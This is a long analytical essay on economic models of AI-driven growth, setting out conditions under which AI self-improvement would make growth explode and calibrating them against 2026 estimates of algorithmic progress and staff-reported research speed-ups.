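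Chow, Halperin and Mazlish showed that real interest rates have tended to be higher where forecasters expected faster growth. Because long-term rates were far below 31 percent, they concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI, whether good or disastrous, within the next few decades.

The test is good at ruling out near-certainty but much weaker at ruling out a moderate probability. Suppose investors think there is a 20 percent chance that within 30 years AI will either make everyone hundreds of times richer or kill everyone. In either case a 30-year bond would be worth almost nothing to its owner, so its price today should be about 20 percent lower. That raises its yearly interest rate by only about 0.7 percentage points. A 50 percent chance would raise it by 2.3 points.

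Large changes in long-term interest rates can have causes other than AI. Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded less than zero for much of 2021 and about 2.5 percent in 2025. Expectations about AI could explain some of that rise, but so could government borrowing and the Federal Reserve's efforts to reduce inflation.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi avoided part of this problem in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) by looking at the weeks around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term interest rates typically fell after a release and stayed lower. Under the standard formula, this means investors came to expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. That would be an odd reaction to better AI, though investors may have feared or hoped for something even more capable.

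Another possibility is that the formula leaves out who benefits, because it treats everyone as one average person. Workers who expect machines to push down their wages have a reason to save more, which lowers interest rates even if the economy as a whole is about to boom. The earlier comparison of wages and capital income showed that such a division of gains is quite possible in a no-explosion model.

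Low interest rates are therefore evidence that investors don't consider a boom nearly certain. They are not evidence for or against self-improvement in particular, because a boom caused only by machines replacing workers would have the same effect on rates. Investors may also be wrong about how fast AI will advance, as most other forecasters have been.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He included his own forecasts, which predicted faster progress than most.

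| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long people take | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
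| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: not yet | Not yet |

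The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks he may have been too optimistic about one thing, the leading companies' revenue. His median forecast was 225 billion dollars by the end of 2026.

Forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. The median was also about right on a test of AI research skills and fairly close on two other tests. It was far off only on Cybench, a test of hacking, where it was 20 percentage points too low. So forecasters can predict AI progress reasonably well a year ahead, at least on some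 tests, and still be badly wrong over longer periods. This is a reason to worry more about a model's ten-year assumptions than its one-year assumptions.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he put many of his forecasts halfway between the new trend and the slower old one, but the new trend continued. He also misread the early test scores. When progress is steady, a low test score often rises by a similar multiple each year, so going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20 percent. Todd had treated the rise from 2 to 4 percent as comparable to going from 10 to 12 percent.

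These misses are evidence against any model that assumed slow AI progress, but less clear evidence against leaving out self-improvement. If a model takes AI progress as an input, a modeller can correct the error by assuming faster progress and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Progress may have been faster than assumed because AI helped its developers, or because companies spent far more on chips and found better ways to train models. Telling these explanations apart requires estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research, which none of the forecasts in the table provided.

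### Why output can lag behind AI progress

Some readers will find the last two rows of Todd's table hard to reconcile. AI solved a major open problem in mathematics within two years of a survey in which AI researchers expected that to take three decades. But most executives say AI hasn't changed how much their firms produce per worker.

Part of the explanation is how little people use AI at work. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and American employees reported 1.8 hours. Suppose an employee with a 40-hour week uses AI for 1.5 hours and finishes work that would otherwise take two. That saves half an hour, or 1.25 percent of the week. The firm's output rises by that much only if the employee spends the half hour on something equally valuable and nobody else holds up the work. More capable AI makes little difference to this until people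 give it more work.

The AI industry is also still small compared with the economy. If AI accounts for a tenth of a percent of output and triples in a year, it directly adds only 0.2 percentage points to growth. An industry can grow explosively for several years before national statistics clearly show it, as long as its effects on other industries remain modest.

Cunningham and colleagues add a reason that would apply even if adoption were fast. They distinguish *narrow capabilities*, which help AI improve its own algorithms, from *broad capabilities*, which raise output in the wider economy. An AI might become extremely good at making training programs run faster, where a computer can check every attempt within minutes, but get hardly any better at running a hotel. The feedback between AI and AI research depends on narrow capabilities, so it could become strong while the effect on output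 stayed weak. The feedback could also be limited if AI became good at only some of the tasks that AI research requires.

For these reasons, weak output growth is poor evidence that AI isn't improving itself. Strong growth would also be poor evidence that it is, since the economy in Hanson's model grows by 45 percent a year without self-improvement. An economist can use ordinary GDP figures to show that AI has not yet transformed production, which is useful for forecasting next year's wages. Defending a no-explosion model's assumption about self-improvement would require data from inside AI research, such as whether algorithms improve faster when developers have better AI but the same number of staff and chips.

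## Calculating where a model stops applying

People who collect data from inside AI research need to know which quantity to measure and what value of it would matter. For several models, they can find both with a short calculation, by adding the missing feedback to the equations and solving for the point at which steady growth stops being possible.

### Hanson's economy with learning

The variant of Hanson's model mentioned earlier replaces the fixed pace of technological progress in his main model with learning by doing. General technology $A$ rises with all the output that the economy has ever produced, and the price of computers $P$ falls with the number of computers ever built:

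$$A \propto (\text{total past output})^{\varphi}, \qquad P \propto (\text{total computers built})^{-\psi}$$

When output grows steadily at the rate $g_Y$, total past output grows at that rate too, so technology improves at $\varphi g_Y$. The number of computers grows faster, at $g_Y + d$, where $d$ is the rate at which their price falls. That makes $d$ equal to $\psi(g_Y+d)$, or $\psi g_Y/(1-\psi)$. Putting both results into the growth equation of the main model and collecting the terms in $g_Y$ gives

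$$g_Y = \frac{\tilde\alpha\, g_H}{1-\beta-\varphi-\tilde\gamma/(1-\psi)}$$

As before, $\tilde\alpha$ is the weight on human labour, $\tilde\gamma$ the weight on computers, $\beta$ the weight on other capital and $g_H$ the growth rate of the human population. Population growth is the only variable on the right-hand side that still comes from outside the model. The denominator contains all the feedback. A 1 percent rise in output raises output by a further $\beta$ percent through extra capital, $\varphi$ percent through better technology, and $\tilde\gamma/(1-\psi)$ percent through more numerous and cheaper computers. As long as these three terms add up to less than 1, growth depends on the slow growth of the population. If they add up to 1 or more, the economy has no steady growth rate.

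Hanson set $\varphi = 0.23$ and $\psi = 0.89$ to match his main model before machines start to replace people. A doubling of total past output then raises general technology by 17 percent, and a doubling of the number of computers built cuts their price by 46 percent. The two versions diverge as soon as machines take over a little human work:

| Weight on human labour | Denominator | Growth with learning | Doubling time with learning | Doubling time in the main model |
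|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.088 | 4.3% a year | 16 years | 16 years |
| 0.241 | 0.006 | 57% a year | 15 months | 14 years |
| 0.24 | −0.003 | No steady rate | None | 14 years |

Hanson's figure for the middle row is 13 months, because he used less rounded values of $\varphi$ and $\psi$. The formula holds only while the denominator is positive, so the growth rate of minus 132 percent it gives in the last row is meaningless.

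Steady growth ends when the denominator reaches zero, at a human weight of about 0.2403. Each unit of weight that moves from people to computers lowers the denominator by $1/(1-\psi)$, so computers can take over $0.088 \times 0.11$, or about 0.0097, before reaching that boundary, which is only 4 percent of the human weight. If experience cut computer prices less steeply, with $\psi$ at 0.5 and $\varphi$ adjusted to keep the 16-year doubling time, computers could take over 18 percent of it.

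Close to the boundary, small changes in the parameters have large effects. At a human weight of 0.241, the doubling time is over five years if $\psi$ is 0.88 and 15 months if $\psi$ is 0.89. If $\psi$ is 0.895, there is no steady growth. Data on past computer prices are unlikely to be precise enough to tell these values apart, so the calculation is better at showing that a boundary exists than at locating it.

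The feedback in Hanson's variant runs through production, so this boundary does not mark the point at which AI starts to improve itself. Calculating that point requires a model of AI research.

### A condition for AI research

Cunningham and colleagues build one up in steps, starting from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

$$\dot A = L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

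$A$ is now algorithmic efficiency, $\dot A$ is the amount by which it rises per year, and $L$ is research labour. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the equation of Trammell and Korinek from earlier, with the same $\lambda$ and $\beta$. (This $\beta$, which measures how much harder new ideas become to find, has nothing to do with Hanson's weight on capital.)

The elasticity of $\dot A$ with respect to $A$ is $1-\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.5, a 1 percent rise in efficiency increases the yearly improvement by 0.5 percent. The improvement grows more slowly than efficiency itself, so the growth rate falls. If the number of staff stays the same, the growth rate has halved by the time algorithms are four times as efficient. Economists have found elasticities well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, which is why steady progress there has taken more and more researchers.

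The next step is to add AI. Capability, $C$, depends on algorithmic efficiency and on training compute, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. Better algorithms now affect further improvement in two ways, directly and through capability. To find the overall effect, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along each path and add up the paths:

$$\text{total elasticity} = \varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}$$

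In each subscript, the second letter is the cause and the first is the effect. Suppose that 1 percent more efficient algorithms make AI 0.5 percent more capable, and that 1 percent more capability speeds up improvement by 0.6 percent. The path through capability contributes $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$. Adding a direct effect of 0.5 gives a *total elasticity* of 0.8. If AI became more useful in research and the 0.6 rose to 1.0, the total elasticity would be 1.0.

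The last step is to compare the total elasticity with 1. When efficiency rises by 1 percent, the yearly improvement rises by a percentage equal to the total elasticity. The growth rate is the improvement divided by efficiency, so its percentage change is the total elasticity minus 1. With staff and compute held constant, growth therefore slows as efficiency rises if the total elasticity is below 1, stays constant if it is exactly 1, and speeds up if it is above 1. A model that rules out this self-sustaining acceleration stops applying once the total elasticity exceeds 1.

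Ord explains that if AI does all the research, the amount of AI labour is compute multiplied by efficiency. Substituting this product for $L$ in the Jones model gives a total elasticity of $1+\lambda-\beta$, so the boundary is $\lambda=\beta$, as in the earlier example of machines replacing researchers.

Algorithmic efficiency is convenient to measure because it has a natural unit, the compute needed to do a fixed job. Capability has no natural unit, so a growth rate in capability means little unless we know the scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen in roughly a straight line. The ratings are logarithms of playing strength, so the same progress is exponential if we measure a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent.

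The boundary for efficiency, though, doesn't depend on the scale used to measure capability. Squaring the capability score doubles the effect of algorithms on capability and halves the effect of capability on research, so the product of the two effects stays the same.

Cunningham and colleagues also rearrange the condition so that each part is easier to estimate. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and compute for experiments into a single quantity, research effort $R$. Subtracting the direct effect from both sides and dividing by $1-\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}$ then gives

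$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot A,R}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The left-hand side is the *feedback product*. Its first factor is the return to research, the second is how much research effort rises with AI capability, and the third is how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency. If the direct effect alone is below 1, the feedback product crosses 1 at the same point as the total elasticity, but the two numbers differ elsewhere. In the example, a total elasticity of 0.8 corresponds to a feedback product of $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$, so an estimate of 0.6 and another of 0.8 may describe the same situation.

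Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reached a closely related threshold by a different route, asking whether a small extra gain in capability grows or shrinks over successive rounds of development. The answer depends on

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

where $a$ is how much a gain in capability could raise later research productivity, $\chi$ is the fraction of that potential which survives testing, review and other delays in the development process, and $\sigma$ is how fast further progress becomes harder. Gains grow if $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1. Because Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale of costs, this is essentially the feedback product in other symbols.

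Two of Burtsev's results help locate the boundary. First, $\mathcal{R}$ doesn't include the basic speed of research, so a company that hires more people or buys more chips can make faster progress without getting closer to the threshold. Fast progress is therefore not proof of self-amplification. Second, just above the threshold, gains grow so slowly that they are hard to distinguish from ordinary progress. Even when research is very fast, the time an improvement takes to reach the next model, $\tau$, limits the growth rate of these gains to $\ln \mathcal{R}/\tau$. If $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.2 and $\tau$ is six months, an extra gain takes at least 1.9 years to double, however much developers spend.

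### Several kinds of research, and the money to pay for them

So far, we have assumed that compute is constant. But AI also helps engineers design chips, and the revenue from AI pays for more of them. Davidson and colleagues derived a condition for explosive growth in their model of linked research sectors that covers both technological and economic feedback loops.

With several sectors, a single elasticity is no longer enough. The calculation needs a table, or matrix, that lists how much a 1 percent rise in each stock speeds up the growth of each of the others and of itself. Take two sectors, software and chips, with these made-up values:

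| | 1% better software | 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the yearly improvement in software by | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Raises the yearly improvement in chips by | 0.3% | 0.8% |

Neither sector could sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.8 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1 percent, the yearly improvement in each rises by $0.8+0.3=1.1$ percent, so both growth rates go up. This 1.1 is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue. In general, some mix of improvements across the sectors raises every sector's yearly improvement by the same multiple of that sector's own gain. The dominant eigenvalue is that multiple, and growth accelerates if it is above 1.

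Links between sectors matter only if they form a loop. In Cunningham and colleagues' simple version of the rule for two sectors, each below 1 on its own, growth accelerates if the product of the two links is greater than the product of the two shortfalls from 1. Here the links multiply to 0.09 and the shortfalls, 0.2 each, multiply to 0.04, so growth accelerates. If better software helped chip designers enormously but better chips did nothing for software, the product of the links would be zero and neither sector would accelerate.

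Burtsev applies the same mathematics to companies that learn from one another. If each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.6 from its own work and gains another 0.5 from the other's work, the combined number is 1.1. Each company could correctly report that its own feedback was too weak to sustain an acceleration while the industry was already accelerating.

Economic output adds further feedback loops. Cunningham and colleagues show that, if compute and data grow in proportion to output, acceleration requires three contributions to add up to more than 1. The first is the feedback product. The second comes from output that pays for training compute and generates data, which make AI more capable. The third comes from output that pays for research compute. In an invented example, the feedback product is 0.6. If a 1 percent rise in capability raises output by 0.2 percent, the second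 and third contributions are 0.16 and 0.14, for a total of 0.9. If it raises output by 0.3 percent instead, they become 0.24 and 0.21, and the total rises to 1.05, which is above the threshold even though AI has become no better at AI research.

Output can mean GDP or one company's revenue. A company whose better models bring in more money can buy more chips and train still better models long before AI has any visible effect on GDP. This loop is already running. But building data centres and chip factories takes time, so Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the loop inside AI research.

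The simulation by Davidson and colleagues that reaches infinite growth within six years includes both kinds of loop. That result assumes full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere, so it doesn't predict when either will happen.

### Three paths that start out alike

The following simulation is an illustration and does not come from any of these papers. It uses the equation that Ord discusses,

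$$\dot A = kA^{r}$$

where $r$ is the total elasticity and stays constant. Efficiency starts at 1, and $k$ is 1.10, a growth rate that would triple efficiency in a year if it didn't change. Staff and compute are constant.

| Time | Total elasticity 0.8 | Total elasticity 1.0 | Total elasticity 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.31 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 1 year | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 2 years | 6.2 | 9.0 | 18 |
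| 3 years | 13 | 27 | 217 |
| 4 years | 23 | 81 | 38,000 |

After three months, the paths are almost identical. After a year, the gap between them is smaller than the spread in published estimates of algorithmic progress, which range from about threefold to tenfold a year. After four years, one path has reached 23 and another 38,000. The path that reaches 38,000 goes to infinity at about 4.6 years.

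The table also shows how to calculate a model's domain of applicability. Suppose an economist assumes that efficiency will triple every year, when the total elasticity is really 1.2. The model's figure is 13 percent too low after one year. The true figure is twice the model's after two years, 8 times after three and about 470 times after four. If the economist can tolerate being off by a factor of two, the model is good for two years. Updating it every year would make its errors seem acceptable for a while. For example, extrapolating from the first year gives a forecast of 12 for the second, when the true value is 18.

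The growth rate is a better indicator to watch than the level. With a total elasticity of 1.2, the growth rate is 28 percent higher after one year than at the start, whereas with 0.8 it is 18 percent lower. Even on the explosive path, the growth rate takes 2.3 years to double, which is half the time it takes to become infinite, so someone who waited for it to double before acting would have used up half the available time. Each later doubling takes half of the remaining time.

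In reality, staff and compute keep growing, which makes the paths harder to tell apart. If extra research inputs raised $k$ by 25 percent a year, the path with a total elasticity of 0.8 would triple every year indefinitely, just like the path with an elasticity of 1.0 and constant inputs. We can therefore infer little about the total elasticity from steady growth unless we also know how fast the inputs grew.

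Ord argues that no finite stretch of data can show whether growth is heading for infinity, because that depends on what happens at levels of efficiency nobody has reached yet. The elasticity could later fall from above 1 or rise from below it. Growth can even accelerate forever without becoming infinite. If $\dot A$ equals $A\ln A$, for instance, the total elasticity is 1.43 when efficiency is 10 and 1.14 when it is 1,000. It keeps falling towards 1 without reaching it, so the growth rate keeps rising, but efficiency is finite at every date. Ord still counts a measured elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and suggests also looking at how the elasticity has been changing and how far developers could shorten each round of improvement.

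### How bottlenecks end an acceleration

The simulation's least realistic assumption is that the elasticity is constant. Research needs people, data and several kinds of compute, and if any of them runs short, better AI speeds up progress less. In the formula, $\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}$ or $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ falls, and the total elasticity can drop back below 1. According to Benjamin Jones (2025), how much AI speeds up research in any field depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

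*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows how the first two interact. The Jones model measures all research effort on one scale, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that need people. The table below applies his formula to a laboratory with 100 human researchers, assuming that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half. Each entry is the laboratory's total research output, measured in multiples of what one human researcher would produce alone.

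| Share of research tasks AI can do | Compute for 10,000 AI researchers | Compute for 100,000 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 396 | 400 |
| 90% | 5,500 | 9,300 |
| 99% | 10,100 | 93,000 |

When AI can do half the tasks, having ten times as many AI researchers adds almost nothing, because progress is limited by the tasks that only the 100 people can do. When AI can do 99 percent of the tasks, the laboratory with less compute has reached its limit of 10,100 researchers, human and AI combined. Letting AI do the last 1 percent wouldn't help that laboratory, since the same compute would be spread over more tasks.

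An acceleration on fixed compute therefore needs AI to do more of the tasks and also to become cheaper to run. Tadepalli turns this into two conditions:

$$\lambda\eta > \beta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda\mu > (1-\sigma)\beta$$

When the level of AI technology rises by 1 percent, each unit of compute does $\eta$ percent more research on the tasks AI can do, and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by $\mu$ percent. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is $\sigma$, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ have the same meanings as in the Jones model. Exceeding one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. If $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are both 1, $\sigma$ is 0.5, $\eta$ is 1.5 and $\mu$ is 0.3, AI's research output per unit of compute grows quickly enough, but the human-only share shrinks too slowly and progress eventually stalls.

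In this model, AI never takes over every task, but growth can still explode if the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks fast enough. So the survival of some human work in AI research doesn't rule out an explosion.

Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers. Those researchers may not achieve much without compute for their experiments too. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily researchers' thinking can replace experimental compute, and gets opposite answers from two models. In the first, thinking and compute are good substitutes. In the second, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, each is nearly useless without the other, so automated researchers would speed up progress little unless compute also grew.

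Training compute could be a further limit. It is usual to assume that capability equals efficiency times training compute, so that better algorithms can always make up for a lack of chips. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative, in which an algorithm is of no use until there is enough compute to exploit it:

$$C = \min(A,T)\times T$$

With training compute $T$ at 100, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising efficiency further, to 1,000, does not increase capability. There is some evidence that progress in algorithms has helped large training runs more than small ones, which is consistent with this version. But developers may have found such algorithms because they expected their compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they, or an AI doing their work, would have a reason to search for algorithms that suit smaller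 runs, so the limit might be weaker than past data suggest.

An acceleration can also end because AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training a model takes two steps, each using half the compute, and AI can improve only the second. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts total compute to 55 percent of the original, and making it infinitely efficient cuts it only to 50 percent. A 1 percent improvement in the second step raises overall efficiency by 0.5 percent at the start, but by only 0.09 percent after the tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking an idea takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and less where it takes many, as in designing a new architecture.

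Improvements also run out as a method nears its limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast. Burtsev builds this into a model in which progress gets harder as capability approaches the limit of the current research paradigm. If the limit is set to 1, the difficulty term $\sigma$ is $2/(1-x)$ at capability $x$, and the feedback term $\chi a$ stays at 3, then $\mathcal{R}$ starts at 1.5, falls to 1 a third of the way to the limit, and is 0.75 halfway there. The acceleration would be temporary unless a breakthrough moved the limit.

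Ord thinks it particularly likely that the time needed for each round of improvement will stop falling. Suppose every round makes AI 20 percent better, and automation shortens a round from a year to a month but no further. Progress would speed up from 20 percent a year to almost ninefold a year, then continue at that rate until AI approached some upper limit and levelled off. Models of an intelligence explosion therefore also have limited domains of applicability, since one with accelerating growth would fit the first of these phases well and the later ones badly.

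None of these bottlenecks is enough by itself to make a no-explosion model safe to use. A spurt that ends after efficiency has risen a thousandfold could still make a forecast badly wrong. For the model to be usable, a bottleneck has to take effect before the error exceeds what the user can tolerate.

### Different boundaries for AI and the economy

A model of the economy can still apply even if AI research crosses its boundary, because narrow capabilities, the ones that help AI improve algorithms, may advance without much change in broad ones. Cunningham and colleagues replace $C$ with narrow capabilities in the total elasticity, and broad capabilities don't appear in it.

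The condition for broad capabilities is stricter or looser depending on whether their benefit from better algorithms shrinks or grows as efficiency rises. If the benefit shrinks by 0.3 percent for every 1 percent rise in efficiency, the total elasticity minus 0.3 must exceed 1. Cunningham and colleagues call this correction of −0.3 a superelasticity because it is the elasticity of an elasticity.

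The simulation's explosive path has a total elasticity of 1.2, while the corresponding number for broad capabilities is 0.9. By the time efficiency has risen 32-fold, algorithms are improving twice as fast as at the start, but broad capabilities are growing 29 percent more slowly. This could happen if a task such as managing a hotel required training on more data of the right kind, and better algorithms couldn't replace that training. An economist who looked only at the hotel would then see no sign that algorithms were improving faster.

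The separation is unlikely to be complete. Even a narrow acceleration would strongly affect some industries, because the tasks where AI can check its own work include much of mathematics and programming as well as the improvement of algorithms. The acceleration might also spread, since an AI working only on its own training could discover a way to learn from very few examples, which would help with almost any job.

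The economy could also cross a boundary first. In Hanson's variant, growth starts to accelerate without any AI research, and in the model with economic loops, revenue that pays for more chips can be enough to accelerate growth even if algorithms barely respond to better AI. A measurement that places the world safely below one boundary may provide no evidence about the other. An economist forecasting wages therefore needs the condition for broad capabilities and output, while someone forecasting one AI company's lead over another needs the condition for algorithms.

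## Measuring how close the world is to the boundary

To tell whether AI research has crossed its boundary, economists need to estimate the three factors in the feedback product: the return to research, the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. Self-sustaining acceleration requires a product of 1. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated it at a little over 0.5. Their estimate is rough, and reasonable changes to the inputs can push it above 1.

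### The three factors

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both growth rates are logarithmic, so tripling in a year counts as 1.10 and a tenfold rise as 2.30. If efficiency and effort both triple every year, the return is 1. If effort has to grow tenfold for efficiency to triple, the return is 0.48.

To measure efficiency, researchers estimate how much compute older algorithms would have needed to match a new model. Research effort combines staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Researchers weight each input's growth by its share of spending, assuming that companies spend more on inputs that matter more. Suppose staff take a third of the budget and grow 2.5-fold a year, while compute takes the rest and grows 3.3-fold. Research effort then grows threefold. These figures are in line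 with published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect.

The other two factors require a scale for capability. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on dozens of tests into one number. On this index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. The second factor is the proportional increase in research effort from a one-point gain in ECI.

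This second factor is the hardest to measure. One way is to study how much AI speeds up whole research projects. The other is to estimate it from spending. Older estimates suggest that gaining one ECI point is equivalent to having 15 to 30 percent more compute for running AI. If companies spend a tenth of their research budgets on running AI researchers, a point adds only 1.5 to 3 percent to total research effort. But no company has published that share, and the estimates of a point's effect are based on research from 2023.

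The third factor is the best measured. Across past models, the ECI score rises by about 4.5 points each time training compute doubles, or 6.5 points for each unit increase in its natural logarithm. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute. That assumption is doubtful if new algorithms work well only in large training runs, as explained in the earlier discussion of training compute.

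### The September 2026 calibration

Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which makes the return to research 1. With a capability response of 6.5, the feedback product exceeds 1 if each ECI point adds more than about 15 percent ($1/6.5$) to research effort. Anthropic would be at the boundary, for example, if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15 percent more productive.

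They then compare this threshold with what Anthropic's staff report. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. By spring 2026, staff using a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, said that it made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold speed-up is 9 percent a point, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. The feedback product is then

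$$1 \times \frac{\ln 4}{16} \times 6.5 \approx 0.56$$

To reach 1 over the same 16 points, the speed-up would have had to be almost twelvefold.

The comparison isn't exact, because the fourfold speed-up is for Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. A bigger problem is that 9 percent is an average over more than a year. If the last eight points had produced the whole speed-up, each would have added 19 percent, and the current product would be 1.13. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is probably increasing, so an average below the threshold doesn't prove that the latest models are below it.

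### How far the inputs could move the answer

The table below is an original calculation using Cunningham and colleagues' formula. It holds the capability response at 6.5, the capability gain at 16 points and the growth of research effort at threefold a year, and varies the other two inputs.

| Yearly algorithmic progress | Return to research | Feedback product if AI makes research 2 times as fast | Feedback product if AI makes research 4 times as fast |
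|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Threefold | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Tenfold | 2.10 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

All three rates of progress come from published estimates. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found 1.5-fold progress for small models in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The threefold figure is a 2024 estimate for pretraining in general, and the tenfold figure is a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI for the whole process of building a model. The product exceeds 1 only if progress is tenfold and the staff's fourfold figure is accurate.

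Ho's figure may be too high for this purpose. New algorithms tend to save more compute in larger training runs, so some measured progress comes from companies scaling up, whereas the boundary concerns progress at constant compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the error with invented figures. A company's 2026 model uses $3\times10^{25}$ operations and matches what its 2025 algorithms could have done with $10^{26}$, a 3.3-fold gain. But when the company trains the 2026 algorithms with only the $10^{25}$ operations it used in 2025, they match what the old ones could do with $2.5\times10^{25}$, a 2.5-fold gain. Using the second figure would lower the return to research by about a quarter. Davidson expects the error to be small if companies compare algorithms every few months, and much larger if they compare them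 over years in which compute grew a thousandfold.

The threefold figure may be too low. Cunningham and colleagues note that estimates of the compute used to train models since 2024 are uncertain. If a model reached its capability with less compute than outsiders estimated, its algorithms must have been better than estimated. For example, if outsiders' compute estimates were correct at first but three times the true figure two years later, algorithms improved 5.2-fold a year instead of threefold, and the product with a fourfold speed-up is 0.84 instead of 0.56.

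Research effort could also be growing faster than threefold a year, which would lower the estimated return because the same progress would have taken more work. With tenfold progress and fivefold growth in effort, the return is 1.43 and the product is 0.81 instead of 1.18. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues note that this suggests much faster growth in effort, but they could not include it without knowing how large the share was. If this use rose from 0.1 to 10 percent of research spending, it added only about a tenth to total effort.

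Dividing the two growth rates also gives the right return only while progress is steady. When effort starts to grow faster, progress speeds up gradually, so the ratio is too low until progress catches up. A falling ratio could therefore mean that ideas are getting harder to find or that an acceleration has just begun.

### Why people overstate how much AI helps them

The fourfold speed-up is a staff estimate, and people tend to misjudge how much time AI saves them. In an early 2025 experiment, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, found that people overestimated the time savings from AI by an average of 40 percentage points.

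Even an accurate estimate of time saved can exaggerate the benefit. Suppose a researcher used to spend five days a week on experiments. With AI she finishes them in three and spends the other two building dashboards that would have taken ten days by hand. The week's work would have taken 15 days without AI, so she truthfully reports a threefold speed-up. But if the dashboards are worth only as much as one day of experiments done without AI, the value of her work has risen by a fifth.

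METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but median answers to three questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier experiment, gave the lowest answers of any group. Seven people gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could examine the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. The sample isn't representative, since only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and heavy users of AI reported larger gains.

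The median respondent also thought that AI was already multiplying the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025. If the same was true at Anthropic, the staff's fourfold speed-up includes some gains from before the 16-point rise, which lowers the feedback product from 0.56 to 0.46.

Even if staff really are four times as productive, research effort grows less than fourfold, because it also depends on compute for experiments, and AI that speeds up people doesn't supply more chips. If staff and compute matter equally, making staff four times as productive only doubles research effort. The twofold column of the table then applies, and even tenfold progress gives a product of just 0.59.

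### What Anthropic has measured

The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research employees. It asked them about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should reduce the problem with the dashboards. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote, nevertheless expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. It also gives several measures that don't depend on what staff believe:

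- In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's new code by May. Favaro and Clark call the eightfold figure almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.
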